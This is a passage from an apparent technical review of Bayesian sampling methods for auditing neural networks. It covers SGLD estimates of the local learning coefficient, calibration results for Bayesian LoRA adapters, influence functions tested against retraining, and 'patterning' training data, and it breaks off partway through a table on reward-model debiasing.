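λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*))

where E is the average over the localised posterior. A short calculation shows why it works. If V(s) is proportional to s^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss near s is proportional to s^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβs). The excess loss therefore has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

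Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that this choice makes the estimate unbiased in the limit of large n. The theorem assumes that the prior confines the weights to a bounded region, which a Gaussian prior does not do.

The prior also adds a bias of its own. Under the Laplace approximation, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. That is almost 1/2 when nβh is far above γ, 1/4 when the two are equal, and almost zero in a flat direction. For an ordinary minimum, λ̂ is therefore roughly half the number of directions that the data constrain more tightly than the prior does. A chain that spreads too widely overestimates λ, and a chain that has not spread far enough underestimates it.

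### The deep linear network benchmark

Computing λ exactly is impractical for most networks, but Aoyagi published a formula for deep linear networks in 2024. The cross-shaped loss w1²w2² from earlier comes from the smallest such network, with two layers of one unit each and a target of zero, and its λ is 1/2. For two layers of width 100 and the same target, the formula gives a λ of 3,750. An ordinary minimum with the same 20,000 weights would have a λ of 10,000.

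Hitchcock and Hoogland used such results to build a benchmark. For each test, they chose a depth, a width and a target linear function, and constructed weights that compute that function exactly. They then applied random changes of basis between the layers, which make the weights look less artificial but leave λ the same. The sampler started from these weights, without any training. In an earlier test, Lau and colleagues could compare their estimates only with a lower bound on λ.

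The benchmark has two kinds of minimum. "Special" minima are a network's most degenerate ones, where many families of solutions cross. "Generic" minima are usually less degenerate. Finding λ at a generic minimum requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited those tests to networks of up to about 10,000 weights. The tests at special minima used four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The largest class had up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000.

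The study compared five samplers: plain SGLD, its RMSProp and Adam-like versions, SGHMC and SGNHT. It varied the step size and recorded the relative error in λ, the spread of the errors and the share of runs that failed numerically.

At 10 million weights, every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size. Plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The RMSProp and Adam versions tolerated a wider range of step sizes and combined low average error with low spread. These two versions were still the best at 100 million weights, though by a smaller margin, and their advantage was less clear at 100,000. They were also better at ranking networks by complexity, and they ranked networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. An auditor who only needs to know which of two checkpoints is more complex can therefore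 use a less accurate sampler.

The samplers behaved differently on the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both kinds of minimum:

| Sampler | Special minima (most degenerate) | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Underestimates, with high variance | Accurate |
| RMSProp SGLD | Slight overestimates at most | Consistent overestimates, less variance |
| Adam-like SGLD | Slight overestimates at most | Consistent overestimates, less variance |
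| SGHMC | Fairly accurate, less precise | Fairly accurate, more precise |
| SGNHT | Fairly accurate, less precise | Fairly accurate, more precise |

Here the two momentum methods did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates, and they could not check whether these persist at generic minima of larger networks. They therefore prefer RMSProp SGLD mainly because of its results at the most degenerate minima of large networks, and because users can easily tell when something is wrong.

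At large step sizes, RMSProp SGLD gives clear warning signs, since its estimates of λ are orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest possible value, and its loss trace has large spikes. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, with no obvious sign in the trace. Plain SGLD separately underestimates λ at special minima, and increasing the step size there did not significantly reduce the error but caused more runs to fail.

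The true coefficient is unknown for the attention heads in the small language model, so that experiment could test only consistency. RMSProp SGLD gave similar curves over training across a range of step sizes, while plain SGLD gave inconsistent ones. RMSProp SGLD also had fewer spikes in its loss traces.

The benchmark is good evidence that these samplers can recover information about the local shape of a loss with 100 million weights, despite the lack of proofs. It is weaker evidence that coupling scores are accurate, because λ̂ depends only on the average loss. That average combines contributions from different directions, so their errors can cancel. For example, a chain with twice the correct variance in half of the constrained directions and no variance in the rest would return exactly the right λ̂ for an ordinary minimum, but many of its covariances would be wrong. A chain can also score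 well without exploring perfectly flat directions, because they contribute nothing to λ̂.

Deep linear networks are also unusually regular test cases. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in these networks always equals half the number of independent directions leading away from the set of solutions, but it can be lower in other models. Real networks can therefore be degenerate in ways that the benchmark does not include.

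### How long a chain takes to forget its start

The relaxation time of plain SGLD in a flat direction is 2/(εγ) steps, as given earlier. Over that time, the influence of the starting point falls by a factor of about 2.7. After t steps, the variance has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−εγt) of its final value, 1/γ. The table shows times and percentages calculated from these formulas, not measured, for three pairs of settings from the range in published work.

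| γ | ε | Relaxation time (steps) | Share of final variance after 500 steps | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 99% | 100% |
| 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,333 | 53% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

At γ = 300, a chain of 500 draws, recorded one per step, ends before one relaxation time has passed and reaches only about half the variance of the localised posterior. In the top row, the chain reaches the right variance, but its successive draws are so similar that, by the earlier formula, 500 of them are equivalent to only one or two independent draws in a flat direction.

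The bottom row has the step size that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks. At this step size, even directions with some curvature settle slowly. With nβ = 72,000 and a burn-in of 45,000 steps, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.015 to reach 63% of its final variance by the end of burn-in. Directions with less curvature would add too little to λ̂. This might explain some of plain SGLD's underestimates, though Hitchcock and Hoogland varied the step size and did not propose this themselves.

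Slow relaxation can also make unrelated losses appear coupled. The correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and running them for longer does not reduce it. If the losses on two unrelated examples depend on different flat directions, and the chain is much shorter than the relaxation time, one chain could easily show a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 between them. Averaging the correlations from 15 independent chains reduces the standard deviation to about 0.13. Extra chains therefore help more than modestly longer ones, although they do not correct the missing variance.

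Steep directions relax much faster. With γ = 300 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶, a direction where nβh is 30,000 relaxes in about 13 steps. Couplings between ordinary examples depend mostly on steep directions, so they should converge first. If hidden mechanisms lie mostly in flat directions, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue, the scores that matter most for detecting them are the slowest to converge. Raising γ shortens the relaxation time, but it also makes the prior override more of the loss's curvature, which is the information sampling is supposed to add.

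Preconditioning changes the calculation by giving each weight its own step size. If a weight's typical gradient is 0.01, RMSProp SGLD multiplies its step size by up to 100, which can cut a relaxation time of 1,333 steps to about 13. The speedup depends on the flat direction lining up with individual weights. If the loss is steep in w1 + w2 and flat in w1 − w2, both weights have large gradients, so the preconditioner shortens the steps for both and movement along the flat direction stays slow.

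The correct distribution of some weights is known in advance, so they can be used to check a sampler directly. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image have no effect on the training loss, so their posterior must equal their prior. In their work on sparse networks, Arnstad and colleagues found that their draws of these weights did follow the prior. An auditor could do the same check with the input embeddings of tokens that never occur in the sampling data, if the model does not reuse those embeddings in its output layer. Under the localised posterior, each of these weights should vary around its trained value with variance 1/γ. A much smaller variance would show that the chain was too short to cover the flat directions. The check works best with plain SGLD, because a preconditioner takes unusually long steps in weights without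 gradients, which would make mixing look faster than it is for the other weights.

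## Are the resulting uncertainties calibrated in large models?

Nobody knows the true posterior of a large language model, so researchers cannot check samples from it the way they can in a deep linear network. Instead, they usually average the model's predicted probabilities over the sampled weights and test whether the averaged confidence matches the accuracy. The averaged predictions are often well calibrated, but that is only weak evidence that a coupling score is right.

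### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N test answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (N_m/N) |acc_m − conf_m|

Here N_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m is the fraction that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. The other common measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the average of −log p(correct answer), which is the ordinary loss on test data.

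Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, and four are right. It gives the other five with a confidence of 0.6, and three are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.05, or 5 points. The NLL is 0.61. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.8 would bring the ECE to zero and the NLL to 0.59. A model that had a confidence of 0.7 in all ten answers and got seven right would also have an ECE of zero, but no one could tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. Its NLL would be 0.61.

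### What calibrated predictions leave open

People use "calibrated" for at least three properties, so I give each its own name. Predictions are calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, and ECE measures the gap between the two. Samples are faithful if they match the distribution in the formula. An audit score has known error rates if the auditor knows how often it flags normal cases and how often it misses abnormal ones.

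Temperature scaling calibrates a single network's predictions without posterior samples. It divides the network's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, to make the probabilities less extreme. Because the weights never vary, an auditor has no covariances to compute.

Even with weight samples, ECE and NLL depend only on the average probability for each input, whereas a coupling score depends on how the losses on two inputs vary together across samples. Suppose two weight settings are equally likely, and the correct answer to question A has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The correct answer to question B might have the same probabilities in the same order or in reverse. Both questions average 0.7 either way, so ECE and NLL are identical, but the correlation between the two losses is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

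Testing whether samples are faithful requires a known posterior. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) tests SGLD on a linear model with 20 weights, whose posterior has an exact formula. With minibatches of 64, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sampled and exact posteriors, which is zero when they match, was 0.84 at the larger of two step sizes and 0.063 at the smaller. Exact draws would have given about 0.055 because of sampling error alone.

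Faithful posterior samples can still give badly calibrated predictions. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) used NUTS to sample about 7,000 weights on top of a frozen language model. The predictions tended to be overconfident, and at least one confident answer was wrong. This is weak evidence, since the dataset had only 30 questions and its answer key wrongly gives Kyoto as the capital of Japan.

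The auditor has to measure error rates on cases already known to be normal or abnormal. In the earlier two-weight example, the auditor flagged an ordinary case even with exact covariances at γ = 1. A score from a biased sampler can still have well-measured error rates if the bias stays the same from one use to the next.

### The cold-posterior effect

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues asked *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the posteriors of an image classifier and a text classifier, and found that the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. The predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

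p_T(w) ∝ p(w|D)^(1/T), with T below 1

This cold-posterior effect is awkward for Bayesians because setting T = 0.1 amounts to counting the prior and every training example ten times. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes this as deliberately underestimating uncertainty.

One proposed explanation is data augmentation. Image classifiers often train on cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, and averaging the loss over these copies does not give the log-probability of any proper model of the labels. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect when they ran their full-batch sampler without augmentation.

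Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the usual likelihood is wrong because benchmark datasets keep only images on which human labellers agree. If three labellers each independently choose a label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. The correct posterior then contains the cube of the usual likelihood, so this posterior looks cold to anyone who ignores how the dataset was made.

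Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was at fault. When they drew networks at random from a standard Gaussian prior, each network tended to put nearly all images in the same few classes, which is a poor starting assumption for a classifier.

The cold posterior effect probably has no single cause. Noci and colleagues showed in 2021 that augmentation, curated labels and a bad prior can each produce it alone. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that it persists even with a valid likelihood for augmented images. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that it appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits the data. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering does not change predictions. But in its own experiments on agents learning simple games, where data are scarce at first, colder posteriors did better. Arnstad and colleagues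 regard the effect as a reason to question both the sampling methods and the priors.

Auditors also choose a temperature, but usually one above 1 rather than below it. With a million training examples, setting nβ = 1,000 counts each example as a thousandth of an observation, which is equivalent to a likelihood temperature of 1,000. The debate weakens the case for treating β = 1 as the correct value, but it does not establish which value auditors should use.

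The effect of temperature also depends on what it applies to. Cooling the whole localised posterior multiplies both nβ and γ by 1/T, which preserves their ratio and therefore the correlations in the Gaussian approximation. Changing nβ alone alters the ratio and the correlations.

### Bayesian adapters for language models

Most calibration results for language models come from distributions over low-rank adapters or the last layer, not over all the weights. The usual test is to fine-tune an adapter on multiple-choice questions and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on new ones.

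Laplace-LoRA (2024) was the first clear success. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports Laplace-LoRA's results for Llama-2-7B on a small version of Winogrande, a set of two-choice commonsense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an expected calibration error of 30.8 points and a negative log-likelihood of 2.75. Laplace-LoRA reduced these to 7.8 and 0.66, while accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.9%.

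Most newer methods are variational, meaning they train the parameters of a simple distribution to approximate the posterior. BLoB, also from 2024, learns a mean and a variance for each weight in the adapter matrix A. In 2025, Samplawski and colleagues introduced ScalaBL, which varies only a short vector between the two adapter matrices. The table gives ECE in points from their comparison of the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over eight training runs.

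| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 20.1 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Winogrande, medium | 16.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 10.1 | 37.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 4.2 | 33.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Laplace was well calibrated on three datasets and very badly calibrated on the two ARC sets. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 85%, so overconfidence could account for at most 15 points of the calibration error. The model must have assigned far too little probability to correct answers. A Gaussian that was too wide would have this effect, although the paper does not identify the cause.

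ScalaBL's results show that a method can be well calibrated while modelling very little of the posterior. It adds 912 parameters, half of them means and half variances, so its distribution covers only 456 numbers in a model with 7 billion weights. Its ECE is close to that of BLoB, which adds about 1.6 million parameters. Coupling scores from such a distribution would miss any dependence that does not pass through those 456 numbers.

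The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrinks in larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary fine-tuning already had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.2 on OpenBookQA and 1.0 on ARC-Easy, and neither variational method had a lower ECE. An ensemble of three separately trained adapters was often best. The Laplace approximation ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

Samplawski and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, that temperature scaling rivalled the Bayesian adapters on OpenBookQA for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods helped when training data were scarce, but all the methods' results converged as the training set grew. The researchers recommend temperature scaling with a validation set for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

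Temperature scaling worked less well on longer answers. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on math problems that it solved step by step. The ECE was 12.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7 with temperature scaling, 8.4 with BLoB, 7.1 with Laplace and 5.8 with their own variational method, Bayesian-LoRA. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the range was narrower, from 9.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.3 with Bayesian-LoRA. They don't report how much these figures varied across runs.

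A model can also have a low ECE and still make serious errors. On small Winogrande, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE, at 4.9, but its NLL was 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. A few very confident mistakes could explain the difference.

### Predictions on unfamiliar questions

An auditor cares most about unusual inputs, where calibration is worse. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on other subjects. The table again gives ECE in points.

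| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 39.7 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 33.6 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 16.5 |
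| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 33.5 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

Every method got worse, and none had an error below 11 points on the last four subjects. Last-layer Laplace looked fine on familiar questions but was about as badly calibrated as ordinary fine-tuning everywhere else. It did improve the NLL, from 2.19 to 1.27 on engineering, so it removed some of the most extreme confidence.

Samplawski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B. On chemistry questions, the ECE was 23.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, 14.3 for Laplace, 16.2 for BLoB and 16.9 for ScalaBL. The chemistry set has only about 100 questions, so at an accuracy near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 4 points, even if all the questions fell in one bin. The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the three Bayesian methods is therefore more convincing than the ranking among those three.

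Their 2026 benchmark also added noise to medical scans. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuning left an 8-billion-parameter model confident in its wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian methods made it much less sure. Temperature scaling was competitive here too.

### The prior precision

All the Laplace results depend on the prior precision, which sets the width of the Gaussian where the data do not constrain it. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues measured this dependence by fitting one Laplace approximation to each fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model and varying only the prior precision. They used four text-classification tasks with 64 to 4,096 training examples.

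Choosing the precision on validation data gave the best NLL. The paper's formula, which needs no validation data, gave an NLL 0.03 to 0.09 higher. It still beat the fine-tuned model without a posterior in all 46 runs, and beat the marginal-likelihood choice in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 256 or more examples, fitting an output temperature on validation data nearly closed the remaining gap. With 64 examples, the validation set had only 13, and fitting a temperature made both NLL and ECE worse.

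They also used disagreement between the sampled predictions to detect inputs from a different task. On the three sentiment tasks, the precision from their formula gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 and beat the validation-tuned precision in 30 of 34 runs, although validation tuning gave better NLL overall. On news articles, the validation-tuned precision was slightly better at detection. The precision that gives the best predictions is therefore not always the best for detection, so an auditor would need to tune for detection directly.

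Jiang and Park centred their Gaussian on a released checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter language model that fills in masked words in any order. On a set of programming problems, they reduced the ECE from 29.2 to 16.3, while accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.7%. A wider Gaussian could reduce the ECE further, but accuracy would fall substantially. They tried several settings and chose this one for its calibration, so a setting fixed in advance might do less well. On grade-school mathematics, the ECE fell from 10.0 to 6.5, but filling in the least uncertain words first, with no posterior, reduced it to 7.1.

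### Stochastic-gradient sampling on language models

There is less evidence from the kind of sampler that auditors use. Mensch and colleagues sampled only the weights of a two-layer classifier, which took fixed features from a language model with 350 million weights and was trained on 25,000 film reviews. Plain SGLD lost accuracy and had a worse NLL when the minibatches were small. Two variants that limit the effect of large gradients performed better.

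Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, sampled whole adapters for Qwen3-4B. Their sampler, RA-LMC, combines several gradient estimates in a way that limits the influence of outliers. They averaged ten predictions per question and compared it with plain minibatch Langevin sampling and nine other methods, including these:

| Method on OpenBookQA | Accuracy | NLL | ECE (points) |
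|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4% | 0.617 | 7.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 3.1 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 0.317 | 9.3 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 2.8 |
| Plain Langevin sampling | 86.7% | 0.370 | 4.5 |
| RA-LMC | 92.1% | 0.264 | 3.0 |

RA-LMC answered about three more of the 500 test questions correctly than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its lead in NLL is clearer. With a related model that accepts images, RA-LMC had the highest accuracy on yes-or-no questions about medical scans, but its ECE of 5.1 was worse than temperature scaling's 3.6 and BLoB's 2.1.

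These predictions do not show that the samples were faithful to the posterior. Sahin and colleagues prove convergence for a version of RA-LMC whose step-size rule requires quantities that are hard to specify for a large model. In their experiments, they instead used the AdamW optimiser and added Gaussian noise after each update. AdamW rescales the steps and uses momentum, so adding noise this way does not in general make the posterior the stationary distribution.

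They also measured the gradient noise directly, using minibatches of four. The noise grew as the weights moved away from the end of the run, and its size had a heavy-tailed distribution that resembled one with infinite variance. The variance at fixed weights must be finite, because a finite training set has only finitely many minibatches. But rare, very large gradients could still distort a short SGLD chain, and the resulting error in the covariances might not show up in the ECE.

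## Do the scores agree with retraining and with known structure?

A more direct test of a coupling score than calibration is to change the training data, retrain, and compare the result with the score's prediction. The results so far are mixed. Bayesian influence functions match the best classical method on a small image classifier but do worse than a much simpler method on a small language model. When researchers used susceptibilities to choose training data, the retrained models usually changed in the intended direction.

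### The linear datamodelling score

Testing every example separately would take one training run per example. Researchers instead retrain on K random subsets of the data. If τ_ij is the estimated influence of example i on the loss on query j, the predicted loss after training on a subset S is, up to a constant,

prediction_j(S) = Σ_{i in S} τ_ij

The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual losses after retraining. A score of 1 means the predictions put the losses in exactly the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Because the LDS measures only order, a high score does not show that the predicted effects are the right size.

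Papers differ on whether they rank subsets or queries. Park and colleagues take one query at a time and correlate across subsets. The formula given by Kreer and colleagues correlates across queries within each subset, then averages over the subsets. The two versions can give opposite scores. Suppose query A has a loss of 0.1 after training on one subset and 0.2 after training on another, while query B has losses of 1.1 and 1.0. A method predicts 0.2 and 0.1 for A, and 1.0 and 1.1 for B. It correctly ranks B above A for both subsets, so its score across queries is 1. But it gets the direction of change between subsets wrong for both queries, so its score across subsets is −1. An auditor who wants to know the effect of removing data needs the score across subsets.

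### A match on images

Kreer and colleagues tested a ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They retrained it from scratch on 100 random subsets and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

The Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC had similar scores. The Bayesian version was slightly better when the pool of candidate training images was small, and EK-FAC was slightly better when it was large, though the latter difference was within the margin of error. EK-FAC also ran about five times faster. Both beat gradient similarity, which is the dot product of two examples' loss gradients and ignores curvature. They also beat TRAK, which compresses the gradients before correcting for curvature, but that comparison is less fair because TRAK normally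 averages over several trained models and had only one here.

The advantage on small pools could come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses. Kreer and colleagues concede that it could also come just from errors in how EK-FAC approximates the curvature.

Every method's score varied a lot between the five seeds, but within each seed the Bayesian influence function, EK-FAC and gradient similarity gave similar results. Since these methods compute influence in different ways, the variation probably comes from something they share, such as the trained checkpoint or the retrained networks, rather than from sampling noise. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

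A mismatch in training length could also weaken the test. The network that supplied the influence scores had trained for eight passes through the data, but each retrained network had trained for only one. The experiment therefore tests whether scores from a well-trained network predict the losses of much less trained ones.

### A failure on text

For the language-model test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time for one pass over a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences.

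| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian score of 0.110 is also optimistic, because it is the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 retrained models, each average is uncertain by only about 0.01, which is too little to explain the gap. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling. They say nobody yet understands how step size, nβ and γ interact in language models, and they expect better samplers to close the gap.

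The result for gradient similarity makes the failure more puzzling. The best settings were nβ = 800 and γ = 50,000, so the prior dominates wherever the curvature is well below 62.5. In that case, the first-order covariance between two losses is close to the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. If the losses were nearly linear over the sampled region, a perfect sampler should have scored about as well as gradient similarity.

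Some of the shortfall could come from having too few independent draws. For plain SGLD in a flat direction, these settings give successive draws a correlation of 0.95, so the products that make up a covariance have an autocorrelation of about 0.90. The 1,200 draws are therefore equivalent to about 60 independent ones, and a correlation computed from them is uncertain by about 0.13. But the method matched EK-FAC on the image classifier, where the same calculation gives only about 20 independent draws.

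The choice of which weights to sample may matter too. Kreer and colleagues report sampling only the attention weights in their language-model experiments, apart from a few experiments that they list separately. But the fine-tuning changed every weight, so the scores would omit any influence that passes through the other layers, even if the sampler mixed well. Repeating the test while sampling all the weights would show how much of the gap this explains.

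### One retrained model is a noisy measurement

Two networks trained on the same data can differ because the random seed changes their initial weights and the order of the examples. Suppose removing some data raises the average loss on a query from 1.00 to 1.01, while the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The difference between one run with the data and one run without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, 14 times the effect. Reducing that to 0.005 would require averaging over 800 runs with the data and 800 without it.

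Noise of this kind limits the LDS even for a perfect method. If the choice of subset changes a query's loss with standard deviation s, and the seed adds independent noise with standard deviation u, the highest possible linear correlation across subsets is

s / √(s² + u²)

When u is three times s, this limit is 0.32. A rank correlation has a similar limit, so a low LDS can result from noisy retraining as well as from bad predictions.

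Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that attribution should instead predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes when data are removed. The change could be a shift in the average or a more general distance between the distributions with and without the data. Kreer and colleagues describe the Bayesian influence function as a special case, in which the distribution is the localised posterior and the change is a shift in the average.

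Retrained networks start from new random weights and finish in different parts of weight space, whereas the localised posterior stays around one checkpoint. The scores can therefore predict retraining only if the distribution of retrained networks and the localised posterior respond to a change in the data in much the same way. Kreer and colleagues expect this on the hypothesis that ordinary training roughly approximates Bayesian inference. Some theory and experiments support that hypothesis, but nobody has proved it for large networks.

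### Choosing data to change a model

Instead of predicting the effect of random subsets, a researcher can use the scores to choose a change in the data, and then check whether retraining has the intended effect. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row per observable and one column per type of data. To first order and ignoring constant factors, changing the data by dh changes the posterior averages by

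dμ = χ dh

Patterning runs the equation backwards. The researcher picks a desired change dμ and computes

dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹

This is the smallest change in the data that would have the desired effect, as measured by its sum of squares.

Suppose we have two observables and three examples with susceptibilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). To raise the first observable by 1 and lower the second by 1, the formula changes the examples' weights by 1, −1 and 0. The third example's weight stays the same because changing it would move both observables equally.

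The first experiment by Wang and Murfet used a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. Such models develop an induction circuit, a set of heads that continues repeated phrases. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" occurs. The researchers used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely linked to this circuit. They then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each multiplier.

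With a multiplier of 0, the induction heads barely formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated phrases more strongly. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. These results are only modest evidence for the scores, because the selected tokens were largely repeats of earlier phrases, and selecting repeated phrases with a simple rule might have had the same effect.

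The second experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because only a model that counts brackets accepts them.

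Bayesian theory predicts which solution the posterior favours. If A and B fit the data equally well and have local learning coefficients λ_A and λ_B, the odds of A over B are roughly

n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/2 between the rules' coefficients, the simpler solution is 100 times as probable. A researcher can therefore make training favour one rule by adding data that raise the other rule's coefficient.

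Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for sequences that affected the two solutions differently. They found two recognisable types and generated more of each. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have one extra pair of identical brackets and tend to close more brackets than they have opened. Both rules classify all the added sequences correctly. The researchers then trained 100 models on each dataset.

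| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" sequences | More counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" sequences | More nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes worked, and after the first, all 100 models learned to count. This is strong evidence that the susceptibilities contained useful information, because it is not obvious that almost-nested examples discourage a model from learning to nest. But people also contributed by recognising the two types of example and writing a program to generate them.

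The explanation behind the intervention was only partly confirmed. Wang and Murfet checked the local learning coefficients of 15 models on the new data. As predicted, the almost-nested sequences raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution. The almost-equal sequences should have raised the counting solution's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, the nesting solution's by much more. Training still shifted in the intended direction, but for a different reason from the one planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order formula. An auditor therefore can't take a successful intervention as proof that the explanation behind it is correct.

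Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, made a similar prediction about a transformer with 15 million weights. It learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which filled squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top, with a number h controlling how densely the grids are filled. From susceptibilities measured at the squares that had to be filled for a path to exist, the researchers predicted that sparser grids would make paths easier to learn. When they retrained, models did learn faster if the data favoured small h and slower if it favoured large h. The loss and the size of its gradient indicated this result less clearly, although a dot product of gradients showed some of the same pattern.

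The conclusion depended on which grid squares the loss covered. When Hitchcock and colleagues used the loss on the whole grid, the susceptibility mostly reflected how far h was from the middle of the training range.

### Debiasing a reward model

The largest retraining test so far applies patterning to a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked one as better. They tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, partly because the answer marked as better is often the longer one.

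Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to reduce this bias in a reward model based on the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 74,508 answer pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that includes each answer in a plain, a detailed and a formatted style. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong one on Easy questions, the same style on Normal questions, and a less elaborate style on Hard questions. The unmodified reward model got 87.6% of Easy questions and 42.4% of Hard questions right.

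The observables were the losses on these three groups. The researchers chose a target that raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss, computed a weight for every training pair, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the better and worse answers. A second target treated five subject areas separately, which gave fifteen losses. A control used weights that depended only on the difference in length between the two answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two rows are averages over five training runs, and the last is from a single run.

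| Weights based on | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 (another test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
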